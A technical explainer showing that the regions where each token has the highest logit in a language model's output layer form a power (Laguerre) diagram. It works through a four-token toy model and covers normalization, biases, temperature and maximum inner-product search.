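# Power diagrams in the output layer of language models: how softmax divides hidden space among tokens

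## From a hidden state to a token

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list. At each step the model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and its last layer scores each token by comparing the hidden state with a list of numbers stored for that token. The highest-scoring token is the model's top prediction for what comes next. If we treat the hidden state as a point in a space of many dimensions, this scoring rule divides the space into regions, at most one per token, and the same token scores highest throughout each region. The regions have flat walls and no dents. Geometers call this kind of partition a power diagram, or Laguerre diagram.

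The partition follows from the arithmetic of the output layer alone, so a model with random weights also has one. It also does not depend on the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Scott (2026) notes in the self-published guide *Projective Incidence Calculus* that the geometry carries over to any model that sums its components' contributions and ends in a linear readout with a softmax. The linear readout alone is enough to produce the partition.

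### Scores

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens. The vocabulary is the full list of tokens, and V is its size. Tokens match words only loosely. In GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019), "next" with and without a leading space are two different tokens, the capitalized "Next" is another, and a rare word is usually split into several tokens.

The model represents each position in the text as a vector, an ordered list of d numbers. In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) describe the computation of this vector as a running sum. In each layer, an attention block adds an update based on information from other positions, and then a feed-forward block adds another based on that position alone. After the last layer, most models rescale the vector in a step called the final normalization. The result is the hidden state, h.

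The output layer holds the unembedding matrix W, with V rows of d numbers each. Row i belongs to token i and is its unembedding vector, w_i. An output layer can also give each token a bias b_i, a fixed number that raises or lowers the token's score whatever the text. The score itself goes by the name of logit:

ℓ_i = w_i · h + b_i

The dot product w_i · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It also equals ‖w_i‖ ‖h‖ cos θ, where ‖w_i‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the vectors and θ is the angle between them. A token can therefore score high because its vector points the same way as h, or because its vector is long. Ma and Wolfinger report that current models typically set all the biases to zero, which saves parameters.

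The vocabulary is much larger than d. In the smallest GPT-2 model, 768 numbers determine about 50,000 logits, so the logits cannot all vary freely and the model cannot produce some probability distributions over tokens. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. It may matter less for the most likely tokens. The bounds in *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (2026) show that even a randomly initialized output matrix can give accurate probabilities to the m most likely tokens, for fairly large m.

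### Probabilities and choices

Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, because p_i / p_j = exp(ℓ_i − ℓ_j). Adding the same number to every logit therefore does not change the probabilities.

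Many systems let the user adjust the result with a temperature T, a positive number that divides every logit before the softmax:

p_i(T) = exp(ℓ_i / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the top token, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. Dividing all the logits by any positive temperature preserves their order, so the top token stays the same.

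The system still has to pick a token. Greedy choice takes the one with the highest logit:

next token = argmax_i ℓ_i

Sampling instead draws a token at random, choosing token i with probability p_i(T). The top token is exp(Δ/T) times as probable as the runner-up, the token with the second-highest logit, where the margin Δ is the gap between their logits. For any positive margin, this ratio grows without limit as T falls towards zero, so the two methods increasingly choose the same token. According to Scott, providers usually treat a temperature of exactly zero as an instruction to take the top token, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Top-k and top-p sampling are separate controls that discard unlikely tokens before the draw.

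### Four tokens in a plane

Nobody can draw a space of 768 dimensions, but a toy model with d = 2 already shows most of the geometry. It has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and no biases. At the hidden state h = (1, 1) the formulas give these values:

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | Probability, T = 1 | Probability, T = 0.5 | Probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.82 | 0.976 | 0.60 |
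| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.11 | 0.018 | 0.22 |
| C | (−2, −2) | −4 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 | 0.01 |
| D | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.17 |

The dot product is 4 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 4 for A and −2 × 1 − 2 × 1 = −4 for C. Greedy decoding outputs A. The runner-up is B, behind by a margin of 2, so A is about 7.4 times as probable as B at T = 1, 55 times at T = 0.5 and 2.7 times at T = 2.

w_D is a quarter of the sum of w_A and w_B, so D's logit is a quarter of the sum of A's and B's logits for every hidden state h. The bottleneck appears here too, since no hidden state can change D's logit independently of the other two.

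Each token's region of the plane is the set of hidden states h at which that token has the highest logit. The regions show only which token scores highest, but sampling also depends on the probabilities, which can differ a great deal within one region. At h = (0.1, 0.1), A still has the highest logit, but its probability has dropped to 0.33, with B at 0.27, D at 0.26 and C at 0.15. Greedy decoding picks A both here and at (1, 1). A sampler at T = 1 would output a token other than A about two times in three at (0.1, 0.1) and fewer than one time in five at (1, 1).

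### Half-spaces, cells and hulls

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut through space. In a plane the cut is a straight line, like an endless fence across a field, and the half-space is the ground on one side of it. Every comparison between two tokens makes such a cut. Token i scores at least as high as token j exactly when

(w_i − w_j) · h + (b_i − b_j) ≥ 0

and this inequality describes a half-space, as *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) spells out for language models. Write h = (h₁, h₂) in the toy model. Then A beats B where 4h₁ > 2h₂, which is the side of the line h₂ = 2h₁ that contains the point (1, 1).

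A token wins where it beats every other token, so its region, called its cell, is an intersection of finitely many half-spaces. Such an intersection is a convex polyhedron. "Convex" means that the straight line between any two points of the shape stays inside it. A convex polyhedron can be bounded, like a cut gemstone, or unbounded, like the corner of a room whose walls and floor extend forever. A beats C where h₂ > −3h₁. Combined with h₂ < 2h₁, this leaves an unbounded wedge that has its tip at the origin and opens to the right. A also beats D everywhere in this wedge, so the wedge is the whole cell of A.

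The bisector of two tokens is the full line or plane on which their logits are equal. Usually only part of it separates their cells. This part, where the two tied tokens have higher logits than all the others, is called a facet. For example, A and B have equal logits everywhere on the line h₂ = 2h₁. To the right of the origin, their logits are also higher than those of C and D, so their cells touch along that ray. To the left, C has a higher logit than both.

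The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex body that contains them. For nails in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The hull of the four unembedding vectors is a triangle with corners at w_A, w_B and w_C, and w_D lies inside it. The hull encloses the stored token vectors, while the cells divide up the hidden states.

An ordinary Voronoi diagram starts from a set of points, called sites, and assigns every location to the nearest one. If everybody walks to the closest shop, each shop's catchment area is its Voronoi cell. A Voronoi diagram with the unembedding vectors as sites can assign a hidden state to the wrong token. In the toy model, the vector nearest to the hidden state (1, 1) is w_D, which is 0.5 away. Token A still has the highest logit, although w_A is about 3.2 away, because w_A is much longer.

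*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) contains this slip. It correctly defines each token's region as the hidden states where that token has the highest logit, but then equates the region with the set of points nearest to the token's vector whenever the model has no biases and uses one matrix for both input and output. Neither condition makes the vectors equally long, and when their lengths differ, the two sets are not the same, as D shows. Biases can compensate for unequal lengths, but a model with all biases at zero lacks this correction. According to *Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams* (2022), a linear classifier produces an ordinary Voronoi diagram, with the halved vectors w_i/2 as its sites, if each bias equals minus a quarter of the squared length of its vector.

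A power diagram allows for the lengths. It gives each site c_i a number r_i², its power weight, and assigns a point h to the site with the smallest value of

‖h − c_i‖² − r_i²

When all the weights are equal, the power diagram is an ordinary Voronoi diagram. In the plane, and with positive weights, each site is the centre of a circle with radius r_i. For a point outside the circle, the formula gives the squared length of a tangent from the point to the circle. Enlarging a site's circle therefore enlarges its cell. The cells of the output layer form a power diagram with c_i = w_i and r_i² = ‖w_i‖² + 2b_i, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra. Token A gets a circle of radius 4 and D one of radius about 1.1. At (1, 1) the formula gives 10 − 16 = −6 for A and 0.25 − 1.25 = −1 for D, so the point belongs to A, in agreement with the logits.

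### A short history

Imai, Iri and Murota (1985), in *Voronoi Diagram in the Laguerre Geometry and Its Applications*, extended the Voronoi diagram from points to circles, using the length of the tangent line as the distance. In 1987, Franz Aurenhammer set out the properties of power diagrams and algorithms for them. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, applied the idea to neural networks by proving that a layer built from convex, piecewise linear functions partitions its input space as a power diagram, with the sites and weights chosen as above. In June 2026, Scott described the cells of a language model's output layer as a Laguerre power diagram, and in July Ma and Wolfinger based a method for interpreting models on that diagram. By October, *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) was using the same sites, with adjustable offsets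 in place of the biases, to control the size of each token's cell.

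## Why the highest-logit regions form a power diagram

Expanding the square in the power formula turns it into the logit formula, which proves that the cells of the output layer form a power diagram. The same expansion also shows that much of what appears in a drawing of the diagram, such as the position and size of each circle, depends on choices that don't affect the model's predictions.

### The power of a point

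Geometers call the quantity that a power diagram compares the power of a point h with respect to a sphere with centre c and radius r:

pow(h) = ‖h − c‖² − r²

The power is zero on the sphere, positive outside it and negative inside it. When h is outside, the power equals the squared length of a tangent from h to the sphere. The tangent meets the radius at a right angle, so by the Pythagorean theorem its squared length plus r² equals ‖h − c‖². A point inside the sphere has no tangent, but the formula still gives its power, which is all we need to compare sites.

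For the same reason, r² may be negative, even though no real sphere has a negative squared radius. In an output layer, a sufficiently negative bias pushes a token's weight below zero, as Ma and Wolfinger point out. To keep the spheres real, one can add the same constant to all the weights, as Balestriero and colleagues do. This lowers every power by that constant, so the order of the sites at each point stays the same.

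### Completing the square

Now give token i a sphere with its centre at w_i and r_i² = ‖w_i‖² + 2b_i. The power of a hidden state h with respect to this sphere is

‖h − w_i‖² − r_i²
= ‖h‖² − 2w_i · h + ‖w_i‖² − ‖w_i‖² − 2b_i
= ‖h‖² − 2(w_i · h + b_i)
= ‖h‖² − 2ℓ_i

The second line expands the squared distance, and the two ‖w_i‖² terms cancel. The remaining expression depends on the token only through its logit, because ‖h‖² is the same for every token at a given hidden state. The token with the largest logit therefore has the smallest power, and a power diagram assigns each point to the site with the smallest power.

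The identity covers more than the winner. Sorting the tokens by power, from smallest to largest, gives the same list as sorting them by logit, from largest to smallest. The margin is half the gap between the two smallest powers. Even the probabilities follow:

p_i = exp(−pow_i/2) / Σ_j exp(−pow_j/2)

since the common factor exp(−‖h‖²/2) cancels between the top and the bottom.

At h = (1, 1) in the toy model, ‖h‖² = 2, and the numbers come out like this:

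| Token | Site w_i | Weight r_i² | Squared distance from h | Power | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 16 | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| B | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| C | (−2, −2) | 8 | 18 | 10 | −4 |
| D | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.25 | −1 | 1.5 |

D ranks first by plain distance and A ranks third. Subtracting the weights puts A first, B second and D third, which matches the logits. Ranking by angle would also put D first, because w_D makes the smallest angle with h. *Maximum Inner-Product Search using Tree Data-structures* (2012) illustrates the general case with a query whose best matches by angle, distance and dot product are three different points.

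When all the biases are zero, each circle's radius equals the length of its token's vector, so every circle passes through the origin. At the origin, all four powers are zero and all four logits tie.

A site can also lie outside its own cell. At h = w_D, A's logit is 4 and D's is 1.25, so D's site lies in A's cell. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) attributes this to the radius, since in an ordinary Voronoi diagram every site is its own nearest site. A token whose site lies outside its cell can still have the highest logit elsewhere. If B's vector were (2, 1) instead of (0, 2), A's logit at B's site would be 8 and B's would be 5, but B would still have the highest logit at (0, 1).

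Conversely, every power diagram can be produced by an output layer. For a diagram with sites c_i and weights r_i², setting w_i = c_i and b_i = (r_i² − ‖c_i‖²)/2 gives a layer with exactly those cells. A layer without biases can produce only some power diagrams, because all its bisectors pass through the origin.

In *Geometric Relations Among Voronoi Diagrams* (1988), Franz Aurenhammer and Hiroshi Imai proved a general theorem that covers this case. They considered diagrams that assign each point to the site with the smallest value of some distance function, which need not be the ordinary one. They called such a diagram affine if the tie between any two sites is always a hyperplane, and proved that every affine diagram is a power diagram for some sites and weights. Logits meet this condition as long as no two tokens share a vector, because the difference between two logits is linear in h plus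 a constant. Any other rule that scores all tokens on a single scale, and whose ties are hyperplanes, would also give a power diagram. The single scale ensures that wherever A ties with B and B ties with C, A also ties with C, so the three bisectors meet there.

### Planes above the hidden space

The same cells appear if we treat the hidden space as a floor and plot each token's logit, w_i · h + b_i, as a height above the point h. For one token, these heights form a flat, tilted sheet. The vector w_i sets the direction and steepness of the slope, and the bias b_i is the sheet's height above the origin. A vocabulary of V tokens gives V intersecting sheets.

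An observer looking down from far above would see only the highest sheet at each point. This visible surface is the upper envelope of the sheets, the graph of max_i ℓ_i(h). It is made of flat pieces and curves upwards like a bowl. Each flat piece belongs to one token, and the region of hidden space directly below it is that token's cell. Where two pieces meet in a crease, the points directly below the crease form a facet.

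In the toy model all four sheets pass through the origin. A's sheet rises by 4 for each step to the right, B's rises by 2 for each step up the page, and C's rises towards the lower left. The highest parts of these three sheets form an upside-down, three-sided pyramid with its tip on the floor. D's sheet slopes so gently that it touches the pyramid at the tip and lies beneath it everywhere else. At (1, 1), A's sheet has a height of 4, B's 2, D's 1.5 and C's −4. The margin of 2 is the vertical distance between the top two sheets.

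Balestriero and colleagues consider a single unit that outputs the maximum of several linear functions. The graph of each function is a flat sheet, and the points on or above all the sheets form a convex polyhedron because they are the intersection of one half-space per sheet. They prove that the polyhedron's faces, projected vertically onto the input space, are the cells of a power diagram.

A second surface shows where the spheres fit in. Add the paraboloid y = ‖h‖², a round bowl that touches the floor at the origin. In their proof for language models, Ma and Wolfinger use a construction from Aurenhammer that turns a sphere with centre c and radius r into the sheet

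y = 2c · h − ‖c‖² + r²

The vertical distance from this sheet up to the paraboloid is ‖h‖² − 2c · h + ‖c‖² − r², which is the power of h. If the power is negative, the sheet is above the paraboloid at h. The paraboloid has the same height at h for every token, so the token with the smallest power has the highest sheet there. The power is zero where the sheet cuts the paraboloid, so projecting this intersection vertically onto hidden space gives the token's sphere. If r² is negative, the sheet lies entirely below the paraboloid.

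With c = w_i and r² = ‖w_i‖² + 2b_i, the sheet has height 2ℓ_i. Ma and Wolfinger place their sites at half the unembedding vectors, which makes the height exactly ℓ_i. The cells come from the upper envelope of the sheets, as follows from their formulas. A lemma in their appendix mistakenly says the lower envelope, which would show where each token has the lowest logit, but the theorem that the lemma supports is correct.

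### One extra coordinate

A power diagram is also a slice through an ordinary Voronoi diagram with one more dimension. Choose a number M with M² at least as large as every weight r_i², and raise each site off the floor by the height √(M² − r_i²). The hidden state stays on the floor, with 0 as its last coordinate. Its squared distance to the raised site is

‖h − c_i‖² + (M² − r_i²) = pow_i(h) + M²

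Since M² is the same for every site, the raised site nearest to a point on the floor is the one with the smallest power at that point. The power diagram is therefore the cross-section of the raised sites' ordinary Voronoi diagram along the floor.

For the toy model we can take M = 4. Token A has the largest weight and its site stays in the plane, while B's rises by about 3.46, C's by 2.83 and D's by 3.84. The squared distances from (1, 1) are then 10 to A, 14 to B, 15 to D and 26 to C. D was by far the nearest site in the plane, but its height makes it farther away than both A and B.

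A figure caption in the paper by Balestriero and colleagues gets the height backwards. It says to lift each site by its radius, which would put sites with large radii farther away, although a large radius should enlarge the cell. In the toy model, this would leave D nearest to (1, 1), with a squared distance of 1.5 against 26 for A. The paper's formal definition and theorems do not depend on the caption.

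Engineers use the extra coordinate when searching large databases for the stored vectors that have the largest dot products with a query, a problem called maximum inner-product search. Greedy decoding in a model without biases is one such search, with h as the query and the rows of W as the stored vectors. Many fast search methods only find nearest neighbours, so it helps to convert the problem into a nearest-neighbour search. *A Greedy Approach for Budgeted Maximum Inner Product Search* (2016) describes how to do this by adding a single coordinate. If the biases are zero, r_i² = ‖w_i‖², and all the raised sites lie on a sphere of radius M around the origin.

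An earlier conversion was only approximate. Shrivastava and Li published it in *Asymmetric LSH (ALSH) for Sublinear Time Maximum Inner Product Search (MIPS)* (2014), and to their knowledge it was the first link between the two problems. They scale the query q to length 1 and the stored vectors x to lengths below 1. Then they append m further entries, ‖x‖², ‖x‖⁴ and so on, to each stored vector, and m copies of 1/2 to the query. Multiplying out gives a squared distance of

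1 + m/4 − 2q · x + ‖x‖^(2^(m+1))

The last term is the error, which is about 0.03 for a vector of length 0.8 with m = 3 and shrinks quickly as m grows. The single square-root coordinate has no such error.

Hezel, Barthel and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for High-Dimensional LLM Embeddings*, applied the exact version to 256,000 vectors of unequal length from a Llama model. Their program links similar vectors in a graph and searches by following the links. The conversion cut the time to answer all the test queries from about 100 milliseconds to 33. Sorting the vectors in memory then reduced this to 29 milliseconds, and the entry won its task in an indexing competition.

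Another test used a compressed format that keeps each vector's rough direction and discards its length. An exhaustive search in this format found only 8% of the correct matches, compared with up to 71% in a different task where the vectors all had the same length. The two tasks used different data, so the comparison is loose, but a drop of that size fits the geometry, because the power diagram's weights depend on the vectors' lengths.

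### When plain distance is enough

If the weight ‖w_i‖² + 2b_i is the same for every token, the power diagram is an ordinary Voronoi diagram, and the token whose unembedding vector is nearest to the hidden state has the highest logit.

The condition is also necessary, as long as the vectors are all different. In an ordinary Voronoi diagram, the wall between two neighbouring cells is equally far from both sites. Points on that wall can have equal power with respect to both sites only if the two weights are equal. Every site has its own cell, and a chain of neighbouring cells connects any two cells, so all the weights must be equal.

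Without biases, the condition is that all the unembedding vectors have the same length. With biases, setting b_i = −‖w_i‖²/2 makes every weight zero, whatever the lengths. *GleanVec* (2024), a work on vector search, uses the same term to convert nearest-neighbour search into a search for the largest dot product, by appending −‖x‖²/2 to each stored vector x and 1 to the query.

For tokens A and B, the line halfway between their sites is h₂ = 2h₁ − 3, but their logits are equal on h₂ = 2h₁. The two lines are parallel because, as for any pair of sites, both are perpendicular to the segment joining the sites. The logit line crosses that segment four fifths of the way from A to B. The lines bound an infinitely long strip, about 1.34 wide, where B's site is nearer but A's logit is higher. The hidden state (1, 1) is in this strip.

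Mabrok's *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* correctly states in section 6.1 that the highest-logit token is the one with the nearest vector when all token vectors have equal length. Definition 6.1 and the caption to the drawing of the cells omit this condition, so their nearest-vector description is not true in general.

Most of his framework does not need the nearest-vector version. He defines the margin as the gap between the two highest logits, so his measurements of it are unaffected. His formula for the boundary between two tokens also compares logits, so it gives the right hyperplane. Another of his theorems sets a lower limit on distortion, the average squared distance from a hidden state to the vector of its assigned token. The proof assumes that each state is assigned to the nearest vector. Assigning states by logit instead cannot reduce these distances, so if the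 limit holds for the nearest vector, it also holds for logits.

His proposal for adding tokens to a vocabulary has a more serious problem. It favours a new vector that is closer to many low-margin hidden states than their current tokens' vectors are, and it treats those states as the new token's region. But a closer vector doesn't always have a higher logit. Suppose the toy vocabulary contained only A, B and C. A new token at (1, 0.5), the position of D, would be the closest token to the states around (1, 1), but its logit is never above all the others.

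### Other circles, same cells

So far every site has been an unembedding vector, but that was a convention. Choose any positive number s and any vector t, and move the sites to

c_i = s w_i + t, with weights r_i² = ‖s w_i + t‖² + 2s b_i

Expanding the square as before gives the power

pow_i(h) = ‖h‖² − 2t · h − 2s ℓ_i

The first two terms are the same for every token, and s is positive, so the token with the highest logit still has the smallest power and the cells stay the same. Theorem 4.1 of Ma and Wolfinger is the case s = 1/2 and t = 0, with sites w_i/2 and weights b_i + ‖w_i‖²/4. This choice is slightly convenient because a difference in power is then the negative of the difference in logits, with no factor of 2.

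The table compares three of these choices at h = (1, 1). Each entry gives the site, the weight and the power.

| Token | s = 1, t = (0, 0) | s = 1/2, t = (0, 0) | s = 1, t = (−3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0); 16; −6 | (2, 0); 4; −2 | (1, 1); 2; −2 |
| B | (0, 2); 4; −2 | (0, 1); 1; 0 | (−3, 3); 18; 2 |
| C | (−2, −2); 8; 10 | (−1, −1); 2; 6 | (−5, −1); 26; 14 |
| D | (1, 0.5); 1.25; −1 | (0.5, 0.25); 0.31; 0.5 | (−2, 1.5); 6.25; 3 |

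The order is A, B, D, C in every column. In the first column, A has the largest circle and D has the nearest site. In the last column, A has the smallest circle and its site is at the hidden state.

Changing s corresponds to changing the model's sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to dividing each w_i and b_i by T. This moves and resizes the circles and changes the margins, but the cells stay the same.

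The counterpart of t is a vector u added to every row of W. This changes every logit at h by the same amount, u · h, so the softmax probabilities stay the same at every hidden state, but the lengths of the rows can change greatly. With u = (−3, 1), the rows become the sites in the last column of the table, and A's row goes from the longest of the four to the shortest. A's logit at (1, 1) is still 2 higher than B's.

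Shifting the sites can also show that a power diagram is an ordinary Voronoi diagram. If we leave out D and take s = 1 and t = (−1, 1), the sites of A, B and C are (3, 1), (−1, 3) and (−3, −1). Their squared lengths are all 10, so the cells form an ordinary Voronoi diagram with these shifted points as its sites. For a model without biases, such a shift exists whenever the unembedding vectors lie on a common sphere, wherever its centre is. Three points that are not on a line always lie on a common circle, but tens of thousands of vectors in a few hundred dimensions will not lie on a common sphere unless the model's design or training forces them to.

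### What the model fixes

The coordinates of the hidden space are partly a matter of choice. For any invertible d × d matrix G, replacing each hidden state h with Gh and each unembedding vector w_i with the inverse transpose of G times w_i leaves every logit unchanged, because the two changes cancel in the dot product. This transformation preserves distances only when G is a rotation or reflection.

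For example, we can multiply the first coordinate of every hidden state in the toy model by 4 and divide the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by 4. The hidden state (1, 1) becomes (4, 1), and the four vectors become (1, 0), (0, 2), (−0.5, −2) and (0.25, 0.5). The logits are still 4, 2, −4 and 1.5. The squared distance to A is still 10, but the squared distance to D rises from 0.25 to about 14.3, so A's vector is now the nearest. The distance from the hidden state to the line where A and B tie doubles from 0.45 to 0.89, although A's logit still exceeds B's by 2.

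Such a change can turn one working model into another with the same architecture. In many models, the final normalization ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned number. Multiplying one of these numbers by four and dividing the matching column of W by four produces exactly the stretch in the example. If W is not also used as the input matrix, the two models give the same outputs.

A quantity that changes under these operations is a property of the coordinates or of the drawing. Such quantities include the centres and radii, the lengths of the unembedding vectors, the angles between those vectors, and all Euclidean distances. Whether a site lies in its own cell also depends on the coordinates or the drawing. Anyone who reads meaning into a token's centre or weight therefore has to justify their choice of coordinates first.

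Shifting the rows or changing coordinates does not change the logit differences for a given text, so the probabilities, margin and runner-up also stay the same. An invertible linear map keeps flat walls flat and convex cells convex. It can stretch or shear the partition, but it cannot empty a cell or fill an empty one, and cells that share a facet still share one. In every version of the toy model, A, B and C each touch the other two, and D never wins.

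## The shape of the cells in real models

The cells of the toy model are wedges that meet at the origin. Any output layer without biases divides its hidden space similarly, with cones in place of wedges in more than two dimensions. In a trained model, the final normalization also limits which points of these cones a hidden state can reach. Biases, in the few models that have them, can give a cell a different shape.

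### Cones

If every bias is zero, multiplying a hidden state by a positive number s multiplies every logit by s:

w_i · (s h) = s (w_i · h)

If the output layer has no bias, multiplying h by a positive number doesn't change the order of the tokens' logits. The token with the highest logit at h therefore has the highest logit along the whole ray from the origin through h, so each cell is a cone. The bisector of tokens i and j consists of the points where (w_i − w_j) · h = 0, which always include the origin. All the walls therefore meet at the origin, and all the spheres pass through it.

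Moving along a ray from the origin changes the probabilities but not which token is most likely. The softmax at s h is the same as the softmax at h with a temperature of 1/s. In the toy model, A has a probability of 0.82 at (1, 1) and 0.976 at (2, 2), and a temperature of 0.5 at (1, 1) also gives 0.976.

Three rays separate the toy model's cells. A and B tie along the ray through (1, 2), B and C along the ray through (−2, 1), and C and A along the ray through (1, −3). Measured anticlockwise from the first axis, these rays point at about 63°, 153° and 288°. The cells of A and C are therefore cones of 135° each, and B's is a cone of 90°. D has no cell as long as the biases are zero.

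We can also read the angles off the convex hull of the unembedding vectors. Each of the three rays is perpendicular to one side of the triangle with corners w_A, w_B and w_C, so a token's cone measures 180° minus the triangle's interior angle at that token's corner. The triangle has angles of 45° at A, 90° at B and 45° at C, so the cones measure 135°, 90° and 135°, which add up to 360°. The sharper the hull's corner at w_i, the wider the cone of token i.

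The length of a token's vector does not by itself determine the angle of its cone. A's vector is 4 long and C's is about 2.8 long, but their cones are equally wide. Lengthening one vector while the others stay fixed does change the angle, because it changes the hull. If we move w_A out to (8, 0), its corner narrows to about 25° and its cone widens to about 155°, though no length would widen it to 180°.

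In higher dimensions, the width of a cone is its solid angle, the share of all directions it covers. The solid angle also depends on the shape of the hull around w_i, which stays the same when the same vector is added to every row of W.

### The final normalization

Most models use one of two methods for the final normalization. RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalization, divides the vector x by the root mean square of its entries:

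n = x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If we ignore it, the squared entries of n average to 1, so n lies on a sphere of radius √d. The model then multiplies each entry of n by a learned gain. The resulting hidden state is h = g ⊙ n, where g is the vector of gains and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid.

In a toy model with all gains equal to 1, normalization maps both (3, 3) and (100, 100) to (1, 1). To become more confident, such a model has to change the vector's direction before the normalization, because lengthening the vector has no effect. The model can still reach every cone, because each ray from the origin crosses the ellipsoid exactly once.

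The older method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean of the entries and can also add a learned offset β at the end. The formula, as in *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), is

h = g ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x. Subtracting the mean makes the entries of the normalized vector sum to zero, which costs the sphere one dimension. With three coordinates, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, illustrate, only a circle remains.

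With two coordinates, only the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) remain. In the toy model, A wins at the first and B at the second, so C could never win, although its cone covers more than a third of the plane. A real model also loses just one dimension, but it has hundreds or thousands of them.

The constant ε makes the normalized vectors slightly shorter than √d, so the hidden states lie just inside the ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues measured these lengths in two trained models with ε = 0.00001. In both, the lengths clustered near the maximum, but more tightly in a Llama 3 model with d = 4,096 than in a tiny model with d = 64.

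### Folding gains and offsets into the output layer

Let n be the normalized vector before the gains and the offset. The logit of token i is then

ℓ_i = w_i · (g ⊙ n + β) + b_i
= (g ⊙ w_i) · n + (w_i · β + b_i)

If we write the same model in terms of n, its unembedding vectors are g ⊙ w_i and its biases are w_i · β + b_i. Substituting these for w_i and b_i in the formulas for sites and weights gives the power diagram in the space of n. With LayerNorm, the entries of n sum to zero, so we can also subtract from each vector g ⊙ w_i the mean of its entries without changing the logits.

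In these coordinates the possible vectors lie on a sphere, so the angle of a cone gives the share of the sphere where its token has the highest logit. If the toy model has gains of 2 and 0.5, the folded vectors are (8, 0), (0, 1), (−4, −1) and (2, 0.25), and A's cone measures 168° instead of 135°. This share still does not predict how often the model will output A, because the vectors from real text are not spread evenly over the sphere.

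An offset acts as a set of biases. With gains of 1 and β = (0.5, 0), the biases in terms of n are 2 for A, 0 for B, −1 for C and 0.5 for D. In terms of h, the cones have not moved, but the circle of possible hidden states is now centred at (0.5, 0), and A's share of it rises from 37.5% to 48%. With β = (2, 0), the circle no longer surrounds the origin and lies entirely inside A's cone, so the model outputs A whatever the text.

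However, an offset has only d numbers, so it cannot set V biases independently. D's bias of 0.5 is a quarter of the sum of A's and B's, just as its logit is a quarter of the sum of theirs. So no offset can make D win, but an output bias can.

### A cell with walls on every side

Let b_D = 1 and leave the other biases at zero, with no offset. D's logit is now h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 1, and D beats A, B and C respectively where

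3h₁ − 0.5h₂ < 1
−h₁ + 1.5h₂ < 1
3h₁ + 2.5h₂ > −1

The three half-spaces overlap in a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), where D ties with A and B; (2/9, −2/3), where D ties with A and C; and (−4/7, 2/7), where D ties with B and C.

The triangle contains the origin, where D's logit is 1 and the others are 0. D's power weight has risen from 1.25 to 3.25, so its circle has a radius of about 1.8 and no longer passes through the origin. The cells of A, B and C are now cones with their tips cut off.

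Scaling a hidden state can now change which token wins. At (0.1, 0.1), D wins with a logit of 1.15 against 0.4 for A. At (1, 1), A still wins by 4 to 2.5. The two tokens tie at (0.4, 0.4), on the ray through these points. Farther out, the dot products keep growing while the bias stays at 1, so the bias matters less.

No point of the triangle is more than 1.12 from the origin. If the toy model uses RMSNorm with gains of 1, all its hidden states lie on a circle of radius √2, or about 1.41, so none reaches the triangle and the model never outputs D, even though D has a cell. The triangle grows in proportion to the bias, and its farthest corner crosses the circle when b_D exceeds about 1.26. In a real model too, a bias can change the top token only if it is large enough compared with the gaps between logits on the ellipsoid.

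Language models usually have no output bias. Consistent with this, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) compute the logits of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models from W and h alone in *The Direction of Ignorance*. GPT-2 has no output bias either, but its final LayerNorm has an offset. BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text, has both, according to *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023).

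The published weights of an open model show which case applies. An output bias is stored as V numbers beside W, and an offset as d numbers beside the gains. RMSNorm usually has no offset, and if the output layer also has no biases, the cells are exact cones whose common tip is the centre of the ellipsoid.

### Temperature and capped logits

Changing the sampling temperature preserves every cell, even D's triangle, because temperature divides the biases as well as the dot products. Scaling the hidden state changes only the dot products, so in a model with biases it is not equivalent to changing the temperature.

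Some models also cap their logits, for example by replacing each logit ℓ with c tanh(ℓ/c), which stays between −c and c. With c = 5, the logits of A and B at (1, 1) fall from 4 and 2 to 3.32 and 1.90, so A becomes about 4 times as probable as B, down from 7.4 times. The cap applies the same increasing function to every logit, so a higher logit stays higher, and the cells and bisectors do not move. A rule that varied by token, such as a separate cap for each one, could move them.

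### Where token frequency enters

Some tokens are far more common than others, and a model's predictions have to reflect this. Most models have no output bias for each token, which would be the obvious place to store these differences in frequency.

In GPT-2, the offset β of the final LayerNorm partly fills this role by giving each token i a bias of w_i · β. Kobayashi and colleagues compared this bias with the token's frequency in the training text. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.78 in the smallest GPT-2.

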